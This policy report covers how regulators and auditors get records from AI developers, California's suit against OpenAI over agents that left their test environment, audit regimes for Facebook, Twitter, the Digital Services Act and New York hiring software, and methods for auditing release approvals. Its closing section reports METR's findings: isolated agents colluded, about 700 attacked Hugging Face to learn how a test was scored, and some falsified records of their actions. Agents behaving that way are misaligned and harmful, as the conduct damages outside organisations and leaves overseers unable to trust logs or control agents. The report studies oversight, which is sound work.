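| European Commission | Documents, information and access to the model | Technical documentation, including test results, and records of serious incidents | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's attorney general | Documents, written answers and testimony | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and reports of critical incidents | A court order, then contempt |
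| FTC | Documents, written answers, testimony and special reports | Evidence for its advertising claims | A court order, then contempt or other penalties |

### California's subpoena

Alabama demanded OpenAI's records about the agents before California did. In August 2026 its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The subpoena sought all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of states had also written to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it was able to run them in a controlled way. This would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter alone cannot impose that burden.

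California Attorney General Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th about incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball reports that Bonta wanted more detail about the models' security and the risks they pose. The subpoena could address questions that outside reviewers had not. According to Mission Local, researchers whom OpenAI had invited to examine the July incident agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or remedied it.

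California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company gave him publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes his conclusion that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

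OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had not told the public about at least 53 of them.

The first two figures may not conflict, because an agent that left its test environment and did nothing further might count as a loss of control without meeting OpenAI's standard for public disclosure. The totals also depend on what is counted. Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected, and one incident can affect several organisations. A list giving each incident's date, what the agents did and whom OpenAI told would be enough to reconcile the three figures quickly.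 Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give him that level of detail.

OpenAI's silence about the details is more informative than silence usually is, because the company had already admitted that there were incidents. It could have had good reasons not to describe them, such as legal privilege, the affected organisations' confidentiality, or a fear of teaching others how to repeat the attacks. Forty-seven days is also a short time to negotiate the scope of a broad subpoena. But none of these reasons would justify withholding a bare list of dates for long.

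### What the state asks the court to conclude

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law. He asks the court to find that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about those safeguards, and endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) points out that the case differs from other recent state lawsuits against OpenAI because it concerns agents acting outside their developer's control and rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation.

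In the state's deception argument, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the July break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. A large developer that fails to follow its framework violates SB 53, but Bonta did not have to rely on that law. The older statutes cover misleading statements and dangerous activities of any kind, so he can avoid arguing about what counts as a catastrophic risk.

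The court can impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can instead count each misleading statement as a violation. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. He is also seeking a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter more than the money.

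These remedies do not include an adverse inference, which a plaintiff would normally request later, after discovery had shown what was missing. Bonta does make the related argument that the true extent of OpenAI's violations "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As with Iraq's unaccounted-for chemical agent, this is a good reason to order more disclosure but a poor reason to conclude that there were many more violations, since a company may withhold a list of minor incidents simply to avoid bad headlines.

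OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He called its response to the July incident "extensive and transparent", citing the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. His statement is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI ignored the problem than to the claim of obstruction, because a company can publish a lot and still refuse to hand over the one list needed to check whether the publications are complete.

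If the case reaches trial, California's rules of evidence will apply in place of Federal Rule 37(e). Under section 412 of the state's Evidence Code, the court should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence, even without proof of bad intent. Section 412 would closely fit a case in which OpenAI defended its testing with blog posts and summaries while it held detailed logs of each incident. Section 413 also lets the court consider a party's "willful suppression of evidence" when deciding what to infer. A judge would probably apply both sections without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in government lawsuits seeking penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

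OpenAI can avoid both sections by producing the logs in discovery. Bonta's allegation of obstruction would then lose most of its value as evidence about the incidents, although it would still bear on how far to trust the company's promises of transparency. He could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena without suing OpenAI over its conduct. By suing, he gained a party's right to take depositions, but he must now prove his allegations, which he has so far pleaded "on information and belief".

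### Trade secrets, federal law and staff

Trade secret protections limit what the public learns more than what a regulator can see. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, including source code, but does not let a provider refuse a request just because the answer is secret. Reports of critical incidents under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. A developer can therefore give a regulator a full account while its customers see only a redacted version, and its main risk is that the confidential information leaks.

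Federal law could remove the state powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and according to Mission Local, the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law that might override one. The safety commitments that developers made to the White House in autumn 2026 are nonbinding, so they do not override state law either. If Congress acts, it may well target statutes written for AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and spare general consumer protection laws. That may protect Bonta's case, because he chose to rely on older statutes.

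Regulators' scarcest resource is staff who can understand what developers send them. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on research funding and other policy. The office has sought outside technical help through a tender worth about €9 million. Incident reports under SB 53 go to an agency that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. The California complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. The company they are suing says it spent millions of dollars producing records in the publishers' case alone.

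## Audits imposed on technology firms and what they found

A regulator without enough staff to check a company can make the company hire an outside auditor. The FTC does this through settlements, while the EU and New York City have done it by law. In all three cases the company chooses and pays the auditor.

| | FTC settlement with Facebook (2012) | EU Digital Services Act | New York City's Local Law 144 |
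|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | The platform | The employer |
| What the auditor sees | Facebook's account of its privacy controls, and evidence that they operate | By law, all relevant data and premises | Hiring data, often from the software's vendor |
| What the report may conclude | Whether the controls are effective enough | Positive, positive with comments, or negative | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark |
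| Who reads it | The FTC, and the public in redacted form | Regulators, and the public in a version that may have redactions | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website |

### Facebook's assessor and Cambridge Analytica

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It agreed to run a privacy programme and to have an outside assessor report on it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the company's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018).

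Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had meanwhile obtained the data of up to 87 million users, most of whom had never agreed to it. *FOIA Cases*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, dates the collection to 2014–2016, so part of it fell within the period that PwC had cleared. The settlement also covered this subject, since it forbade Facebook to misrepresent how it checked what outsiders did with users' data. The public learned PwC's conclusions only after the scandal broke, when EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the report through a records request.

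Facebook's managers described the company's privacy programme, listed its controls and stated that they worked. PwC tested that statement against criteria that Facebook had also supplied. If one control required every app developer to accept rules against passing on users' data, an assessor could approve it after confirming that every developer in a sample had accepted the rules. This check would not show whether a developer later passed on data, as one did to Cambridge Analytica after accepting Facebook's rules.

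Facebook had known about the transfer since at least December 2015, when The Guardian reported it. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC. Either Facebook did not, and PwC's reliance on management kept the most important fact out of the assessment, or PwC knew about the transfer and still considered the controls effective. In an article carried by the Daily Herald, former FTC commissioner William Kovacic said the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

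PwC reached the opposite view in its next assessment. It could not finish the work, but it told Facebook in June 2019 that it would have found the controls ineffective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The controls may have deteriorated, or PwC may have raised its standards. By then, journalists had also reported where the problems were, and the FTC was investigating.

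A new settlement in July 2019 included a $5 billion penalty and changed the assessor's job. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users. This reporting rule would have removed the doubt about what PwC knew. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter, as MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* explains.

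The assessment under the new order did find gaps and weaknesses, and the FTC cited them in May 2023 when it proposed tighter restrictions on Meta, which contested the proposal. Outsiders learned much less because the report, written by the consulting firm Protiviti, was redacted. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* says the redactions made it impossible to judge whether Facebook had fully complied.

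### Twitter's assessments and Peiter Zatko

Twitter had agreed to a similar settlement in 2011, after intruders gained control of its systems. It had to maintain a security programme and have an outsider assess the programme every two years for ten years. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. The public learned of this from Twitter's own disclosure in October 2019, and the company later paid a $150 million penalty. The assessors were reviewing security, so they could have missed the advertising business's misuse of this data without being careless.

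Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran Twitter's security from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. He told the FTC and other authorities that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, and that about half its employees had access to live systems containing users' data. Twitter called this a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies. Zatko's dismissal gave him a motive to exaggerate, but unlike a visiting assessor, he had worked with the systems every day. He told a Senate committee that the FTC was letting companies "grade their own homework".

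If Zatko was right, Twitter was still not in compliance after a decade of assessments. At both companies, the public learned about the most serious problems from journalists, a whistleblower or the company itself rather than the assessments.

### The Digital Services Act's three opinions

The Digital Services Act requires annual audits of platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. For each duty that applies to the service, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive" if the service complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, or "negative" if it did not comply. The auditor then gives one of the same three opinions on the service as a whole.

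The last complete round of reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services:

| Overall opinion | Services |
|---|---|
| Negative | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive | 1 (Stripchat, a pornography site) |
| No opinion | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |

KPMG is itself one of the auditors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that two other services, Temu and XNXX, had published no report. The 2026 round was still incomplete on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

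A single negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the 19 negative opinions make compliance look worse than it was. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. If failures were independent, a service with 70 duties and a 6% chance of failing each would receive a negative overall opinion about 99% of the time. Google (2025) complained that its services had complied with 94% of their audited duties and still received negative opinions. The complaint is fair, since readers can learn little about which services are worse from a rating that nearly all of them fail.

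The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to challenge it. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on that duty in 43% of the 2025 reports, the highest share for any duty. They gave no negative conclusions on the duties concerning recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

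*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), a review of the first round, found that the accounting firm EY had expressly declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithmic systems. The audit therefore does not show that those systems were fine. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not interpret the law, so for Facebook it copied the Act's wording and added Meta's own definitions. Under these, a "timely" decision on a user's complaint could take 72 hours. Meta was likely to meet definitions it had written itself, but publishing them at least lets outsiders dispute them.

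### Missing evidence and open investigations

Platforms must keep the documents behind their assessments of "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content. In the first round of audits, the consulting firm FTI could not verify that X had kept these documents, or even created them. FTI recorded "no conclusion" on that duty (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). A Delaware judge who found a similar gap in a board's minutes might have inferred that the board never did the work.

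FTI was tougher elsewhere, and its negative findings listed among X's failings a document that X never produced but claimed contained an assessment of the risks from its use of data. In the 2025 round, the auditors of Zalando, an online fashion shop, cited insufficient evidence when they could not reach a conclusion. An auditor who reports no conclusion is being honest about the evidence, but the platform may prefer that result to an adverse finding.

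Auditors have also declined to judge compliance with duties that the Commission is investigating. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks, because the Commission might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence". EY wrote that Meta cooperated fully, so refused access was not the reason. Albert traces the practice to guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, and suspects that the audit firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

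Holznagel argues that nothing in the Digital Services Act allows auditors to skip duties that are under investigation. Auditors never see all the evidence, but they could give an opinion on what they have seen and explain its limits, as FTI did for X. Withholding opinions during investigations leaves the biggest gaps where there is already reason to suspect a problem. In the first round, AliExpress's auditor withheld its opinion on systemic risks because of an open investigation. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

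X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on systemic risk, and 17 of the 19 services audited in both rounds kept their auditor. Changing auditors is legal, however, and X may have had other reasons for doing so.

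In 2025, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think that X had done worse.

A negative finding does not force a platform to change. FTI now audits Pornhub and has found two years in a row that the site does not do enough to protect minors. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to verify all its users' ages, arguing that verification would drive people to less safe sites. Only the Commission can impose a fine, and it must establish the breach itself.

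OpenAI will soon have to commission these audits as well. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audits will test whether ChatGPT complies with the Digital Services Act, which does not require a safety panel to approve a model before release.

### New York's missing audit reports

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such software in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Employers must disclose the ratios, but the ratios don't have to reach 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule.

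*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors usually cannot examine the vendor's code or training data.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

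The 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can use identical software but weigh its score differently, so that only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders cannot see how it decided.

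The 18 reports could mean that 90% of covered employers complied if the law covered only 20 of the 391, but only 9% if it covered 200. Both figures assume that the law covered every employer that published an audit, and one published its audit with a disclaimer saying it was not covered. In the earlier formula, nobody could estimate d, the chance that an employer obeying the law would have left a record, because many could obey it by doing nothing. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

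The published reports were also misleadingly favorable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, reports that people working in the audit industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so an employer's lawyer might reasonably prefer the city's penalty for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day.

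The remaining safeguard was enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department did not use its written procedure for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

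Both reviews covered companies that had published something. The department relied mainly on complaints to find the others, but most applicants would not have known that software had scored them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and in one case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It was unlikely to see much evidence, because its hotline misdirected most test calls. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all 17 potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real.

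### When audits found faults

Auditors found faults most often when they could check a duty without asking the company what it meant. They could check whether a platform notified users promptly, for example, because each notice leaves a time-stamped record. Judging whether a platform "diligently" assessed the risks to public debate is a matter of opinion, and most auditors accepted the platform's opinion. The 43% figure does not prove that clear duties make audits better, because platforms may break the notification rule more often than other rules. But it is consistent with the evidence from Facebook, where PwC approved controls that the company had described for itself.

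Leads from outside also helped auditors. PwC changed its view after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for employers that might need an audit. Auditors working under the Digital Services Act had leads from the European Commission's investigations, but most treated an investigation as a reason to stop.

An auditor's independence matters too, and the best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, to about half of 473 factories and had other people recheck some of the readings. In their 2013 paper, they reported that auditors under the old system often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above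 it. The randomly assigned auditors did this far less, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a committee's deliberations. Still, all three technology regimes let the company choose its auditor, and only the 2019 Facebook settlement clearly gives the regulator power to remove one. X's change of auditor shows why an auditor that criticizes a company might worry about losing the work.

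### Audit rights in contracts

A customer can also negotiate the right to audit a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes this right mandatory in some contracts held by banks, insurers and other financial firms. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents on the supplier's premises.

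Suppose a bank uses an AI model, hosted by a cloud company, to check payments for fraud. Under DORA, the bank can ask who has access to its data, how the supplier tests its backups, and what happens to payments if the model stops working. It can also ask about the model's safety tests if the answer affects the security or reliability of the service. But the supplier could argue that the audit doesn't cover whether a committee properly reviewed the model's ability to help make a biological weapon, because that has little to do with the bank's payments.

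Even customers whose audit clause is broad enough to cover a supplier's safety process seldom have a reason to use it for that. An audit costs money, and most of the benefit of finding a weak process would go to the public. Large suppliers with thousands of customers usually offer them a standard certificate or a report from the supplier's own auditor. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial firms use such reports and share the cost of a joint audit, but it does not let them rely indefinitely on certificates alone for critical functions. A bank that uses a model through a cloud company may also have a contract only with that company, and no direct right to examine the developer that trained the model.

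If the bank finds a fault, its main sanction is to leave, which may mean rebuilding its fraud checks around another model. Confidentiality terms would usually stop it from warning others. A very large customer is in a stronger position because, before signing, it can ask for the safety panel's written approval of each model version it buys. The developer would then owe the customer a specific document, and the customer could tell if it was missing without sending in an auditor.

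## Auditing safety governance inside AI developers

A customer that requires written safety approval for each model it buys won't notice if the developer releases another model to someone else without that approval. An auditor can catch this, but only with access to a list of everything the developer released.

### Testing a claim of approval

To test a developer's claim that its safety board approved every model before release, an auditor has to start with the releases and look for an approval for each one. An auditor who started with the approvals could find 60 of them in perfect order and still know almost nothing about whether the claim is true, because a release that skipped the board has no approval to find.

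The best source for a list of releases is the developer's deployment logs, which show when each version of a model began answering requests. The safety board's own list is less reliable because the board may not know about releases that bypassed it. The auditor can check the logs against records that other people keep for other reasons, such as customers' invoices and cloud computing bills. If a model appears on an invoice but not in the logs, the list is incomplete.

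The auditor also has to define "release" before looking at any results. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India might not count if the term means a public launch. The same question arises for an updated version under an old name, a preview for ten customers, or a model that only the developer's own engineers use. If the developer chooses the definition after learning which models lack approval, it can choose one that excludes them.

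For each release, the auditor compares the approval date with the time the model first went into use. A date typed on a form is weak evidence, and the time the computer system saved the form is better. An approval saved two days after launch may record a decision the board made earlier by phone, so the auditor should ask for messages sent before the launch that mention the decision.

The auditor then checks that the board approved the version the developer deployed, since engineers may train a model further after the board has seen it. The auditor can compare the hash in the approval with the hash of the deployed model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes match, the auditor still has to check the safeguards around the model, because the same model becomes more dangerous if engineers weaken the filter that screens its answers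 or let it run programs on its own.

Interviews can reveal exceptions that nobody wrote down. The auditor should question board members and release engineers separately, and ask whether anyone has told them that a model didn't need to go to the board. At OpenAI in 2023, that question might have uncovered the disputed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo.

Finally, the auditor should read some of the approvals. A board that approved 200 releases out of 200, each within an hour of receiving the papers, has followed the rule but may not have reviewed anything.

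### How many releases to check

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, an auditor can check every major release. If the claim being audited also covers updates and previews, there may be hundreds of releases to check, and the auditor may have to sample them.

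If an auditor picks 30 releases at random from a very large number and finds a proper approval for all of them, she can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 9.5% of all releases lacked approval, or 95 in every 1,000. If a share p of all releases lacked approval, the chance of drawing 30 approved ones would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%.

| Releases checked, with no exceptions found | Highest exception rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of finding no exception if 2% of releases skipped the board |
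|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

A clean sample cannot prove a claim about every model, because a single exception outside the sample would disprove it. The auditor should therefore also select the releases most likely to have skipped review, such as emergency fixes and launches rushed to beat a competitor. She has to report these separately, because the percentages in the table hold only for releases chosen at random.

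If the developer stores its approvals in a database, a program can match all of them to the deployment logs in minutes. The auditor then needs to sample only for the slower work of reading approvals and interviewing people.

### Four levels of assurance

The test relies on genuine deployment logs, which a developer determined to deceive its auditor could alter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an auditor takes on trust. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

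| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less than at level 1 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
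| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception | Little or none on important points | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 audit might confirm that one particular model had an approval, using documents the developer supplied. At level 2, the auditor could probably run the whole test, since Brundage and colleagues include governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors may need. She would still largely have to accept that the logs were real. At level 4, she would have to establish that nobody had edited the logs and that no model was running on computers the logs omitted.

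That last step shows why the higher levels are not currently achievable. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would have to account for all of a developer's computing power, which may be spread across several companies' data centres. She would also have to examine secrets that the developer has good reason not to let her take away. Brundage and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 infeasible for both technical and organisational reasons, and called for research and trials at the leading companies. They suggested having an AI system analyse material that is too sensitive for the auditor to read and report only its conclusions. Somebody would then need to audit that system too, because the auditor would have to trust it.

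Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations could gain work if its proposals succeed. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings rather than the safety of the company. A level 4 audit could therefore establish beyond serious doubt that a developer follows its safety framework, even if that framework is weak. The paper acknowledges that auditing needs meaningful standards.

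### Auditors on the payroll

Helen Toner's problem on OpenAI's board was that it depended on the chief executive for information about the company. To address this, Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team, led by a chief audit executive, that would report directly to the board and follow a plan the board had approved. Listed companies and banks already use this arrangement.

The team could examine the models, the technical systems around them, or the governance that controls their release. A governance audit would cover safety committees and attempts to override them. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind. The findings of these audits also stay valid longest, because reporting lines change slowly. Tests of a model need scarce specialists and go out of date as people invent new ways around its safeguards. But governance audits can't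 show whether a safeguard works, so the proposal is most useful if a company does all three kinds of audit.

The paper leans towards a mixed team, with a permanent chief on staff and outside specialists for particular jobs. The chief could see the most sensitive files, while the specialists would see only what they needed. Companies could also audit more than once a year, or review a single release at short notice.

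An internal auditor with access to the joint panel's files could have told OpenAI's directors in 2022, without being asked, how many GPT-4 enhancements the panel had approved. But she would still be an employee, and directors who wanted honest reports would have to protect her from the executives she criticised, which may be hard in a company dominated by its founder. Her findings would also normally stay inside the company. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board, but it doesn't require an internal audit team.

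### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, as Latham & Watkins notes. Like California's SB 53, it imposes its main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

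Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, whose duties on safety frameworks, risk assessments and truthful statements closely resemble SB 53's. The text supports DLA Piper (2026), which reads the audit as limited to this section, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor could give a developer a clean report without checking whether it had reported its incidents to the state.

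The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. The report must explain the auditor's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

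The Act doesn't require a safety board. Like SB 53, it lets the developer set out its own release process in its framework. If the developer promises board approval for every release, the auditor can test that promise, but she has much less to test if the developer writes only that senior leaders consider the risks. A developer that released one model in twenty without the promised approval might still have "substantially complied", although the auditor would have to report the exception if she considered it material.

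Auditors must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, except that the developer can pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, and an attorney general who opened an investigation might be able to subpoena it.

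A developer that doesn't have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Breaking its own framework is a separate violation with the same maximum penalties, so the attorney general could use a critical report to find violations. The Act creates no presumption from a missing record, and private citizens can't sue under it.

New York has considered a similar requirement. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026) in the State Senate on 15 May, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. The bill had not become law when Cooley compared the states after Illinois acted, and New York's RAISE Act contains no audit requirement.

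| | Illinois SB 315 | New York S. 10373 (a bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it | Anyone without such an interest until 2029, then only verifiers accredited by the state |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer, within 30 days | The verifier, within 60 days |
| What officials may see on request | A redacted report | The unredacted report |
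| Notable extra task | Assess the developer's internal controls | Say where the framework is too vague and whether redactions were justified |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |

New York's version would be better for outsiders. A verifier who writes the public summary can decide which findings to put first, and officials with the full report can check what the summary left out. The duty to point out vague wording would also make it harder for a developer to pass its audit by promising very little.

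### What METR has been allowed to see

Until these audits begin, outside reviewers examine developers by invitation. Such reviews can be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found faults, which developers fixed before release. But developers usually grant access through private contracts and can strongly influence what reviewers examine and publish.

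METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has done some of the most detailed reviews. In August 2025 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5, which it had tested before release. METR could read the model's reasoning, but it relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for facts about how the company had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it examined, provided those answers were accurate. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

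METR had somewhat more freedom in a review of four developers that it published in May 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an unofficial summary, companies could redact their own material but not approve the final text. Any company could also have withdrawn without METR revealing that it had taken part. This probably made companies easier to recruit, but readers can't know whether the four were typical or just the ones that liked their results.

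A few months later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

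OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of what they did, always on a small scale.

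Test logs are harder for people to fake than minutes, but here the systems under test had tampered with the logs. An auditor who relies on computer records should therefore prefer those made by a separate system that the model can't reach.

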